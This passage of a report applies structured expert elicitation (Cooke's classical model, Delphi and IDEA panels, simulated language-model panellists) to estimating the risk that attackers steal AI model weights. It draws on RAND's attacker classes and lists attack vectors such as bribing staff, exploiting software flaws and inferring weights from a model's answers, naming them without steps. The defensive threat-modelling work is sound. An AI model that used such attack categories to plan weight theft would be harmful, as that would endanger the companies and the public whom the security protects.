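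Ten questions give only a coarse measure. The expert with counts of 2, 4, 3 and 1 missed three values out of ten with ranges meant to miss one, and still scored 0.31. The same proportions would score 0.07 over twenty questions and 0.01 over thirty. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare two imaginary experts who give identical ranges for ten questions and differ only in four of their middle values. The first scores 0.83 and the second 0.39, although the second expert's four middle values were exactly right. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and not reading much into differences above that level. In panels from before 2006, 73% of the 322 experts failed to meet even this lenient standard.

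A calibrated expert may still be of little use if their ranges are very wide, such as an hour to ten years for a theft. The model therefore includes an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's answers are. For each question, the analyst takes the lowest and highest values that any expert gave, stretches the range to include the true value if necessary, and usually adds 10% at each end. The analyst then calculates Σ p ln(p/r) over the expert's four intervals, where r is the share of the range that each interval covers. The information score is the average of this sum over all the questions.

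On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 has spread the probability evenly and scores zero. Answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and answers of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. A wide range can also score well if much of the probability sits in a small part of it. Hanea and Nane give the example of 15, 17 and 75, which scores about the same as 40, 50 and 60 because the expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

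An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The table shows an invented panel with a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 77% |
| B | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 23% |
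| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

Expert C gave by far the narrowest ranges and might have been the most persuasive in a meeting. Experts' calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands, while their information scores differ much less, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

The cut-off discourages experts from gaming the test. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016), the proof that experts do best in the long run by stating what they really believe requires a cut-off but does not specify how high it should be. In practice, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the best one. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, this gave one expert all the weight.

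To combine the answers, the analyst averages the experts' probabilities. Averaging their three points instead can make the result badly overconfident. Suppose one expert answers 5, 15 and 25 days and another answers 40, 50 and 60. Averaging their lowest and highest points gives a range of 22.5 to 42.5 days, with a supposed 90% chance of containing the truth. If the probability is spread evenly within each interval on a scale of 0 to 100 days, each expert puts that chance at only about 13%. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaging the points gave results so overconfident that they failed the 0.05 standard in 18 of 33 panels.

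### Performance weights against equal weights

Weighting experts by measured accuracy is worthwhile only if it beats a simple average, in which everyone counts equally. In one panel from Cooke and Goossens' review, 13 information security experts answered ten seed questions. The panel's combined score (calibration times information) was 1.22 with performance weights and 0.72 with equal weights. Calibration was no better, so the whole gain came from narrower ranges.

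That comparison favours performance weights, because the analysts set and tested the weights on the same ten questions. Testing them on the questions the panel was there to answer would be fairer, but the true answers to those rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore split the seed questions from 33 panels run between 2006 and March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They set the weights on about 80% of a panel's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Ten seed questions, for example, can be split into eight and two in 45 ways.

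Performance weights had a higher average combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. The score for performance weights was typically 1.44 times that for equal weights, but the ratio ranged from 0.44 for a panel on surgery to 7.5 for one on flight crew errors.

The gain again came from the performance-weighted answers being about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones. Their calibration score on fresh questions was only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, since calibration scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands. A company that mainly wants to avoid bad surprises might still prefer the wider ranges from equal weighting. The conclusion that performance weights do better depends on multiplying the two scores,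 which is also how the model sets the weights.

The choice of an 80% split also affects the result. Earlier work averaged over splits of every size, and on that measure performance weights did better in 23 of the 33 panels. Colson and Cooke reasonably argue that weights based on one or two questions are too unstable to be very informative, and performance weights did significantly better at every split of 50% or more.

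Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem of testing on fresh questions, got a less favourable result in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended this test and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 panels, but no significant difference when they increased the number to 40.

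Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, and gave the example of a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 0.8 and another says 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 0.5. Removing one tail makes the first expert look better, so that expert gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined chance of tails drops to 0.32 just when the forecast is tested on that tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 0.32. Over ten tosses, this makes the combined forecast look about a hundred times worse than it is.

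The coin example proves that the bias exists, but two experts with opposite views are an extreme case, so it doesn't show how large the bias was in Clemen's panels. Colson and Cooke's test probably still has some of this bias, because removing two questions on which an expert did well also lowers that expert's weight. Their result may therefore understate the advantage of performance weights.

Cooke also found that many of Lin and Cheng's scores did not match the published ones. For example, their performance-weight score for a groundwater panel was 0.95, but the published score was 2.11. For six of the 28 panels, he could not tell which study they had used. Cooke is defending a method he invented, but he and Colson used code written by Justin Eggstaff, whose own analysis with two colleagues had found performance weights ahead in 45 of 62 panels. After removing the overlap between the two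 sets and some panels that Eggstaff had split, Colson and Cooke found performance weights ahead in 54 of 73 panels.

Performance weights seem to beat equal weights more often than not, at least when success means a high combined score on questions similar to the seeds. The advantage was larger in panels with at least one well-calibrated expert. It was not clearly linked to the number of experts or seed questions, so adding experts does not replace the need to find one or two who are good at the task.

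Few of these panels dealt with human attackers. One panel of seven experts assessed terrorism. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, its performance-weighted score on the remaining questions was 1.33 times its equal-weighted score, but the two scores were almost equal when averaged over all ways of splitting the questions. The expert with the best combined score had a calibration score of only 0.02. One panel is too little evidence to show whether attackers are harder to judge than floods or gas pipelines, but it gives no reason to expect them to be easier.

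### Writing seed questions about attacks on AI systems

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by whether they come from the same field as the real questions or a neighbouring one, and by whether the answer already exists. They prefer questions from the same field whose answers will appear shortly after the panel, because no expert can have seen those answers in advance.

| | Answer not yet known | Answer known but unpublished |
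|---|---|---|
| Same field | How many hours will the red team that starts next month need to copy a dummy weights file? | In last year's test, what percentage of attempts to get from the office network to the training cluster succeeded? |
| Neighbouring field | What percentage of a partner bank's 2,000 staff will enter their password on next month's fake login page? | Across 80 break-ins that a response firm investigated, how many days did the typical intruder go unnoticed? |

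Unpublished red-team results are probably the best source for an AI company, since they concern its own kind of system and come with logs. The company has to exclude anyone who took part in the test or read the report. It also has to describe the target in enough detail for experts to reason about it, which may mean revealing weaknesses to outsiders. Using tests of systems the company has since replaced would reduce that risk.

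A seed question should call for the same kind of thinking as the real questions. Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that results on general-knowledge questions do not predict results in an expert's own field. Questions from the right field can also be poor tests. A panel on space debris had to estimate how many pieces of tracked debris entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers varied almost at random. Asking security experts how many AI incidents a public database recorded each month could be a poor test for the same reason.

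Seed questions must also take the same form of answer as the target questions. Analysts almost always use the classical model for quantities such as hours, costs and percentages. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing these with yes-or-no events, and a calibration score for such events needs many more seed questions. Threat models, however, often need the probability that an attack succeeds. The company could instead ask how many of 200 similar attempts would succeed. Small totals cause problems, because an expert who expects one success in ten attempts can only give zero as the 5th percentile, which implies a 5% chance of fewer than zero successes.

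Panels have often used about ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 real questions, though they say this figure comes from experience rather than research. They also suggest having one or two people in the field help write the seed questions. Those people then can't serve on the panel, which is a drawback when few people know the subject.

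### Why accuracy may not carry over to state attackers

Performance weighting assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones, which Cooke and Goossens acknowledge is hard to check. A check was possible in one unusual case, where a Dutch property investor wanted rent forecasts for its own buildings and used office rents in large cities as seed questions. A year later, the analysts collected the actual rents. Over the seed and real questions together, performance weights had a calibration score of 0.82 and equal weights 0.005. This is encouraging, but the score includes the seed questions that were used to set the weights, and rents in the same country resemble each other much more than a hired red team resembles a foreign intelligence service.

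A contracted red team is limited to a few weeks, a fixed fee and legal methods. An OC5 operation has none of these limits and may already have recruited an insider. An expert can learn how long it takes to get past a firewall from many red-team tests without learning anything about how a state would recruit that insider.

Seed questions about the wrong kind of attack can also give too much weight to the wrong experts. Suppose all ten seed questions come from network tests, and a penetration tester gets expert A's results from the invented panel while an intelligence officer gets expert C's. Before any cut-off, the tester has about 150 times the officer's weight, even on the question about bribing an engineer. The model lets weights vary between questions, but only through the information score, because each expert's calibration score is the same for every question. Hanea and Nane suggest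 balancing the seed questions across specialities or running separate panels, but an organiser may find no suitable seed questions for bribery by a state.

The scores may still be useful because they mostly detect overconfidence, and an expert whose ranges are far too narrow for red-team results will probably be no more careful when predicting attacks by a state. But the evidence on general-knowledge questions suggests that calibration depends on the subject. The scores therefore justify caution about experts who did very badly more than they justify large differences in weight among those who did well.

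Weighting also can't correct an error that all the experts share, as when all eight engineers pictured an attack on the main storage server.

Cooke and Goossens say that if no relevant seed questions exist, the analyst should drop performance weights and do something more modest, such as reporting the range of expert views. A company with mixed questions could use performance weights for intrusion times and success rates, where red-team results provide good seed questions, and equal weights for questions about what states would choose to do. The company could also calculate each result both ways. If bribery looks like the bigger threat under only one set of weights, the company should find out which experts cause the difference and whether the seed questions tested their knowledge of bribery.

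## Running an expert panel

The company has to decide how to collect the experts' answers. If it asks them for a number in a group meeting, the first confident speaker may sway everyone else. It could instead send out a form and average the replies, but then nobody will notice if two experts read the question differently. The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol try to let experts learn from each other's reasons without pushing them towards the same answer.

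### From briefing to final estimate

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer in rounds, and between rounds a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the panel's answers and reasons. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version in which experts also talk to each other. Organisers use the name "Delphi" for many variants, so the table describes common practice.

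| Step | Delphi method | IDEA protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Everyone gets the same written material | The same, and experts can ask what a question means |
| Private estimate | A number, with reasons | A range, a best guess and a confidence level, with reasons |
| Shared reasons | Anonymous summary from the facilitator | Each expert sees how their answers compare with the others' |
| Discussion | Usually none | One discussion, led by a facilitator |
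| Private revision | Repeated over several rounds | Once |
| Aggregation | A summary of the last round, sometimes only after the answers converge | Arithmetic, usually with equal weights, and no need for consensus |

Suppose the company asks how many hours a hired team of four would need to copy a dummy weights file. The briefing gives every expert the same description of the team, the target and the defences, and any useful evidence, such as times from earlier tests. Each expert then writes down an estimate and reasons before seeing anyone else's. This protects the panel against conformity and deference to senior members, and leaves a record of each expert's initial view.

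Sharing reasons can bring out a fact that only one person knew, for example that a contractor keeps a backup copy. Experts in an IDEA panel discuss the question to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and examine each other's arguments. Each expert then answers privately again, so they can change their mind without conceding in public, or ignore the group. The organisers combine these final answers, weighting the experts either equally or by their performance on seed questions.

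Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. An IDEA panel can be smaller and quicker. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, report that five to nine experts can be enough, whether they meet in person or work remotely. They found face-to-face discussion livelier but harder to manage, because forceful people can crowd out quieter ones.

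### Four questions instead of one

An IDEA panel asks for each quantity in four steps.

| Question | Example answer | What the step guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of hours? | 20 | Anchoring, or staying too close to the first number that comes to mind |
| Realistically, what is the highest plausible number? | 100 | Anchoring, and neglect of ways the attack could go badly for the team |
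| What is your best guess? | 50 | A hasty answer given before thinking about either extreme |
| How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range contains the true value? | 60% | Overconfidence |

An expert who starts with a best guess of 50 hours may just add and subtract a little to get a range. Starting with the extremes makes them think about how the team could finish early or get stuck. The last question lets experts state their confidence in a range they chose, instead of finding one that fits a fixed confidence level such as 90%. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces overconfidence.

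Because experts choose different confidence levels, the organisers convert all the ranges to the same one. With lowest value L, highest value H, best guess B and a confidence of C per cent, a simple linear rule gives the 90% range as:

- lower end: B − (B − L) × 90/C
- upper end: B + (H − B) × 90/C

The expert in the table was 60% confident, so the rule stretches each side by half. The lower end becomes 50 − 30 × 1.5 = 5 hours, and the upper end 50 + 50 × 1.5 = 125 hours. The expert never gave either number, so the organisers should show the expert the new range and let them correct it. The rule can give impossible results. If the lowest value had been 10 hours, the lower end would have been −10 hours.

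### What discussion and revision add

Hemming and colleagues measured the effect of these steps in a project for the Australian Department of Defence. The department was considering an aircraft it had never flown, called the "Skua" in the study, and wanted to know how many it would lose over the life of the fleet. Experts answered 17 questions about the Skua and 14 usable seed questions, first by spreadsheet and then at a two-day workshop. Twenty people completed both rounds, but the researchers scored only nine because the other eleven had looked up or already knew the source of at least one seed answer. Some of the eleven had followed links they had been instructed to avoid.

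Before the discussion, the typical expert's 90% ranges contained the true value only five times out of 14 (36%). Afterwards, eight of the nine experts did better, typically capturing two or three more true values (18 percentage points). Most were still badly overconfident, and six of the nine failed the 0.05 standard for calibration.

Averaging the experts' answers helped far more than discussion did. Before any discussion, the ranges from the equal-weight combination of first-round answers contained 13 of the 14 true values (93%), although they were about twice as wide as the typical expert's. After the discussion, the combination still captured 13, and its score rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The performance-weighted combinations started with higher scores, from 0.55 to 0.71, but these fell by between 0.03 and 0.22 after the discussion.

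Individual experts may have improved for reasons other than the discussion. No comparison group answered twice without talking, so some of the improvement could have come from answering a second time. The organisers also changed many seed questions between rounds to ask for numbers of aircraft instead of ratios, because the ratios had confused people. Some experts in the room had seen some of the answers, though the facilitators asked them to stay quiet on those questions.

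Discussion had another benefit that the scores do not measure. It revealed that one question about the Skua had two equally valid meanings, so the organisers split it in two. The experts also named more than 200 factors that could affect losses, which the department could investigate. Learning that half its panel had pictured a bribe and the other half a stolen password would help the company more than slightly better ranges would.

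### Two groups that read the same evidence differently

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used the IDEA protocol to study attackers who use AI. It ran into problems that a panel on the theft of weights would also face, although it did not study such theft. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot about a criminal group that has already got into a large company through targeted e-mails. The experts estimated the chance that the group then succeeds in creating and deploying malware with the help of a language model.

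The organisers described the model's capability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts looked at five exercises, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and assumed for each that it was the hardest the model could solve. They had 15 minutes per exercise: seven and a half to read and answer, five to see each other's answers and talk, and two and a half to revise.

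The organisers invited twenty people. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left after the first hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but the organisers excluded two of them for misreading a question. The organisers had given everyone a baseline of 25% for criminals without a language model. The estimates rose to 30–35% for models of that time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65% for a model that can solve even the benchmark's hardest exercises.

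That last range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that real malware development involves many connected problems, so a model's skill at isolated puzzles adds little. They also thought few criminals know how to use such a model well. The table gives each group's average for the first four exercises, calculated from the individual answers Murray and colleagues published.

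| Fastest human time for the exercise | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% |
| 244 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% |

The large drop in group B on the easiest exercise comes from one person, whose answer fell from 75% to 30%. Given the size of the change, discussion seems to have cleared up a misunderstanding, as it is meant to. On the 244-minute exercise, discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the groups apart. Group A's answers went from 40%, 55% and 60% to 55%, 60% and 60%, while group B's went from 32% and 35% to 33% and 33%. The gap between the two averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points.

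The panel was too small to show whether discussion swayed each group's estimates or the groups differed by chance in their membership. For the harder exercises, one group had three experts and the other had two. The private estimates were free of group influence only for the first exercise, because by the second everybody had heard their own group's arguments. Even on the first exercise, two of the three people in group B answered 25% and 25.5%, while everyone in group A answered at least 27%, so group B may have contained more sceptical people.

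A company that ran only group A would have reported about 58%, and one that ran only group B would have reported 33%. Each would have seen close agreement among its experts and taken it as a good sign. Running two groups separately is therefore an easy safeguard. If the groups differ, the organisers can share each group's reasons with the other before the final estimates, though the pilot did not do this.

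The 25% baseline probably influenced the answers too. On the easiest exercise, every revised answer lay between 25.5% and 30%, and one expert's first answer for the second exercise was 25.1%, which makes sense only as a tiny addition to the baseline. Staying near the baseline was reasonable for an easy exercise, but the 25% came from professional forecasters in another study, not from a count of attacks. If the organisers had supplied 40%, the answers would probably have clustered just above 40%. The experts were estimating how much a model adds to a number someone else had chosen. To measure this effect, organisers could ask half the experts for their own baseline before showing them the official one.

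Task order is a related problem. The exercises were arranged from easiest to hardest, and some participants said afterwards that they had felt drawn to raise their estimate each time. Some increase makes sense, because a model that can solve a harder exercise can usually solve the easier ones too. But experts may also add a few points at each step out of habit, so that five exercises produce a larger total increase than two. One expert instead lowered their estimate from 45% to 40% on the third exercise, judging it more tedious than difficult. Randomising the order for each expert would show how much it affects the estimates.

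The experts also asked how strong the victim's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. The organisers noticed that people were answering with different assumptions, so part of the disagreement may have been about what the question meant, as it may have been in the Baltic exercise.

Murray and colleagues suggest that group B's answers could be a lower bound on how much models help criminals. The study does not support this, because nobody measured how often criminals succeed with or without a model. Group B's figure was lower than group A's, but the true effect could be lower than both.

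### Why counts vary more than probabilities

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) gave experts much more time in a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered ransomware attacks by OC3 groups, again helped by language models, on small and medium-sized firms. They estimated ten factors, such as the number of criminal groups, each group's attempts per year, the chance of completing each step and the damage per attack. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each factor at each of five levels of AI capability, and give a range, a best guess, a confidence level and a reason for each. The experts worked alone, met in an online workshop led by people with a strong forecasting record, and then revised their answers alone.

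The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the assumed AI became more capable. This is partly because a 25% chance of success can at most quadruple, while a number of attackers can grow tenfold or a hundredfold. Murray and colleagues say that this difference alone could account for both patterns, though genuine uncertainty about more capable AI probably also contributes.

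The spread matters because the model multiplies the factors to get the yearly damage. Suppose two experts differ by a factor of 1.2 on the chance of success and by a factor of 3 each on the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage. If the same expert gives the higher estimate every time, their totals differ by a factor of 1.2 × 3 × 3 × 3, or about 32. Nearly all of that difference comes from the counts and the damage, which security experts may know less about than the technical steps. The company has the same problem when it multiplies the chance that a bribe works by the number of bribes it expects each year.

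The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. The correlation for each expert varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some people seemed to take disagreement with their peers as a reason for doubt and others did not. A high correlation is little evidence of accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. A facilitator could still compare each expert's range with their distance from the average to decide whom to question, because an expert who is far from everyone else and very sure may have misread something or may know something that the others don't.

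Longer deliberation did not prevent mistakes. One expert gave a figure one third of the baseline, although the question was about how much AI would help attackers. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability on one of the factors. Some of these answers may reflect fatigue, since fifty estimates with four parts each are a lot of work.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that other experts could say precisely where they disagree. A company could reasonably use a panel the same way. If its experts agree on how hard a break-in would be but disagree on how many groups would try, it could look for better data on the number of groups. It should not base its security budget on the product of their estimates.

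### What more experts add

Nine experts are few, and the obvious remedy is to ask more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks from AI, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers, other experts' anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. In total, 214 people finished all three rounds.

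On average, the panel gave a 21.0% probability of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks if organisations took no further measures against the risks (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). The interval describes how much the average might change if the researchers drew another panel from similar people. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true risk lies within it. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

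A larger panel reduces only those errors that experts do not share. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of n experts has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table compares panels whose experts make unrelated errors with panels whose experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, which is an invented value. Some panel sizes come from the SaferAI studies. The others are the smallest and largest numbers of people who rated any single risk in the 272-expert study, where experts rated only the subjects they knew.

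| Experts | Error of the average, unrelated errors | Error of the average, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of σ | 100% of σ |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 9 | 33% | 61% |
| 34 | 17% | 57% |
| 163 | 8% | 55% |

Going from 9 experts to 163 cuts the panel's error by about three-quarters if the experts' errors are unrelated, but by only about a tenth if their errors are modestly correlated. With that correlation, no panel, however large, can get below 55% of a single expert's error. Security experts often share training and sources, so the company would gain more from a tenth expert with a different background than from a hundred more penetration testers.

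The way experts joined the study could also produce a shared error. The researchers invited 826 people through channels they could track, and 163 of them (20%) took part. Others nominated themselves. People who worry about a risk may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and more likely to specialise in it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. They consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms because the two agree to within a factor of ten, but that range would still allow a figure of about 2% instead of 21%.

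A large panel also tends to get broader questions. "Weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from state programmes for autonomous weapons to one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so two experts who both answered 20% may have had very different events in mind. The researchers kept the categories broad because narrower ones would have meant too much work for the participants. The category closest to the company's concern is "AI security vulnerabilities and attacks". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the study, defines this category to include weaknesses in AI systems, software tools and hardware, with results from data breaches to unsafe outputs. An answer about the whole category would not help anyone choose between background checks and faster patching.

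A larger panel makes it easier to see where experts disagree. Saeri and colleagues found that opinions on severity differed most about the chance of catastrophe, while typical estimates were close together. They also asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median rating of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3.

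Some of that contrast comes from the definition of consensus, which required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to equal it. If an item's median is 5, about half the experts or more chose 5, so the item is already close to the 60% threshold. An item can have a median of 3 even when very few experts chose 3.

The procedure may also have affected agreement. In the second and third rounds, the form already contained each person's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. If any of the 58 people who dropped out left because they disagreed with the majority, the final round would overstate the full panel's agreement. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of people who stayed and people who left.

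### Language models as panellists

Because human panels are slow and expensive, some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for nine attack scenarios, so they used human experts for one scenario and simulated experts for all nine. They gave a language model five descriptions of security specialists and asked it to answer as each one. In the scenario that both panels assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

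In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that access to the AI of the time reduced total risk. They reasoned in part that an unreliable tool could slow skilled attackers down. But they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline figures had. This removed the small chance of very high damage and so lowered the average, even where the best guess had hardly changed.

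Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels against known results from three benchmarks, which record how often AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) succeed at security tasks. They hid one agent's result, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the hidden one. With two models they class as frontier, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between the estimates and the true success rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the average of the other agents.

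These correlations are high partly because the panel's job was easy. On the BountyBench benchmark, agents did much better at some types of task than at others, and a panel that knew only the average for each type would have reached a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the actual panel's correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 across all tasks. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate numbers. Estimates of 30%, 50% and 70% for true values of 10%, 30% and 50% have a perfect correlation but are all 20 percentage points too high. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this kind of error and found it was small.

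The agents' names mattered most. When the researchers hid the names of both the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym, the third benchmark. So the simulated experts relied mainly on knowing which AI systems are strong. No published table lists success rates for hired teams or criminal gangs by name, and the test gives no evidence that simulated experts could predict how human attackers would do.

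The simulated experts' plausibility ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. A company that treated them as the limits of what could happen would be wrong at least one time in five, and more than half the time on the worst benchmark.

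This accuracy test used a single round, so it did not test whether discussion or revision helps simulated experts. Lorenz and Fritz looked at revision when they repeated SaferAI's nine-expert study with simulated panels. In the first round, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panel exchanged summaries, the gap between characters fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Five characters played by one model are therefore close to a single opinion repeated five times. Organisers would have to use several models to get some diversity, and even those may have learned from much of the same text.

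They also repeated the SaferAI pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5.0 percentage points from group A's, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. The model may simply have learned the arguments that group A used, so the small gap doesn't show that group A was right, and nobody yet knows which group was.

Simulated panels seem more useful for testing questions than for answering them. In the repeat of the nine-expert study, the simulated experts put the typical ransom well below the baseline. Their written reasons showed that most had multiplied two figures from the briefing, the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount they pay ($550,000), to get $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they wanted the amount paid by those who pay, GPT-5.1's answers moved to within 6% of the human median. The human expert whose figure was three times too low may have made the same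 mistake, if that figure was for the ransom, since $165,000 is a little less than a third of $550,000.

The company could use a simulated panel in the same way before it pays any human experts. It could change the baseline, reverse the order of the questions or reword "success", and check whether the answers change when they shouldn't. A question that confuses several models will not necessarily confuse people, but rewriting it is easy. None of the three benchmarks involves bribing an engineer, so even a perfect record on them would not show that a simulated panel can estimate that risk, which is one of the company's two main worries.

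## RAND's estimates of who could steal model weights

RAND defined the OC1 to OC5 classes of attacker in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). For the same study, the researchers asked experts how likely each class would be to succeed by bribery, software exploits and other routes, and turned the answers into 190 scores, one for each combination of 38 attack vectors and five classes. The company's two worries get the same score for an OC3 group. Bribing staff scores 4 out of 5, and so does exploiting a software flaw, whether the flaw already has a patch or is a "zero-day", which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Whether equal scores mean the two threats are equal depends on how the experts and researchers arrived at them.

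### The experts and the list of attacks

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Frontier AI companies are those that build the most capable models.

| Group | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Government national security staff who specialise in information security | 6 |
| Information security experts from industry | 6 |
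| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
| Insider threat experts | 2 |

Eighteen of the 32 interviewees worked or had worked at frontier AI organisations, so they probably knew the systems a thief would have to get through, but people in such jobs rarely see an intelligence service recruit an informant. Only two specialised in insider threats, although five of the 38 attack vectors work by influencing staff or the organisation itself.

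The researchers collected possible vectors from the literature and from the experts. They kept a vector if it met at least one of three conditions:

- they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully in the real world;
- most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely;
- several experts said that it had happened but that the evidence was not public.

Bribery met the first condition because it has been used in past espionage, but those cases don't show how often an attempt to bribe an AI engineer would work. Several attacks specific to AI met the second condition. A few advanced state techniques met the third, and readers have to trust the experts about those.

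The table lists the nine categories and how far the experts' opinions on each differed.

| Category | Vectors | Example | Spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting an unpatched flaw | Small, except on access to many zero-days |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into revealing a password | Small |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the authentication scheme | Small |
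| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | Small |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Working out weights from a model's answers | Experts agreed that they were very uncertain |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping | Large, especially on signals that leak from hardware |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre | Large |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software the company uses | Large |
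| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | Large |

### From opinions to a score

The experts first gave their own estimates. Nevo and colleagues then showed them draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could discuss the scores in person. This resembles a Delphi study followed by a meeting, except that most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

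This saved the experts' time, but it makes an unchallenged draft score hard to interpret. Everyone may have agreed with it, or nobody who knew the subject may have looked at it. The drafts may also have pulled later opinions towards them, as the 25% baseline probably did in SaferAI's pilot. The table doesn't give the number of experts behind each score or the range of their answers.

The method chapter does not mention seed questions or weighting experts by measured accuracy, both of which Cooke's model uses. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of single numbers, so the researchers could not simply average the answers. They describe each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of the opinions. Another team working from the same notes might have put some scores a point higher or lower.

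The researchers also disregarded an expert's score when the evidence directly contradicted it, as when the expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker but several members of that class had carried it out. This is sensible if the expert meant that the attack was impossible. But the lowest score, 1, covers any chance of success up to 20%, so an attack that worked three times in a hundred attempts would still belong there. Known successes therefore can't disprove a score of 1 unless somebody also knows how many attempts failed.

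### What a score of 4 means

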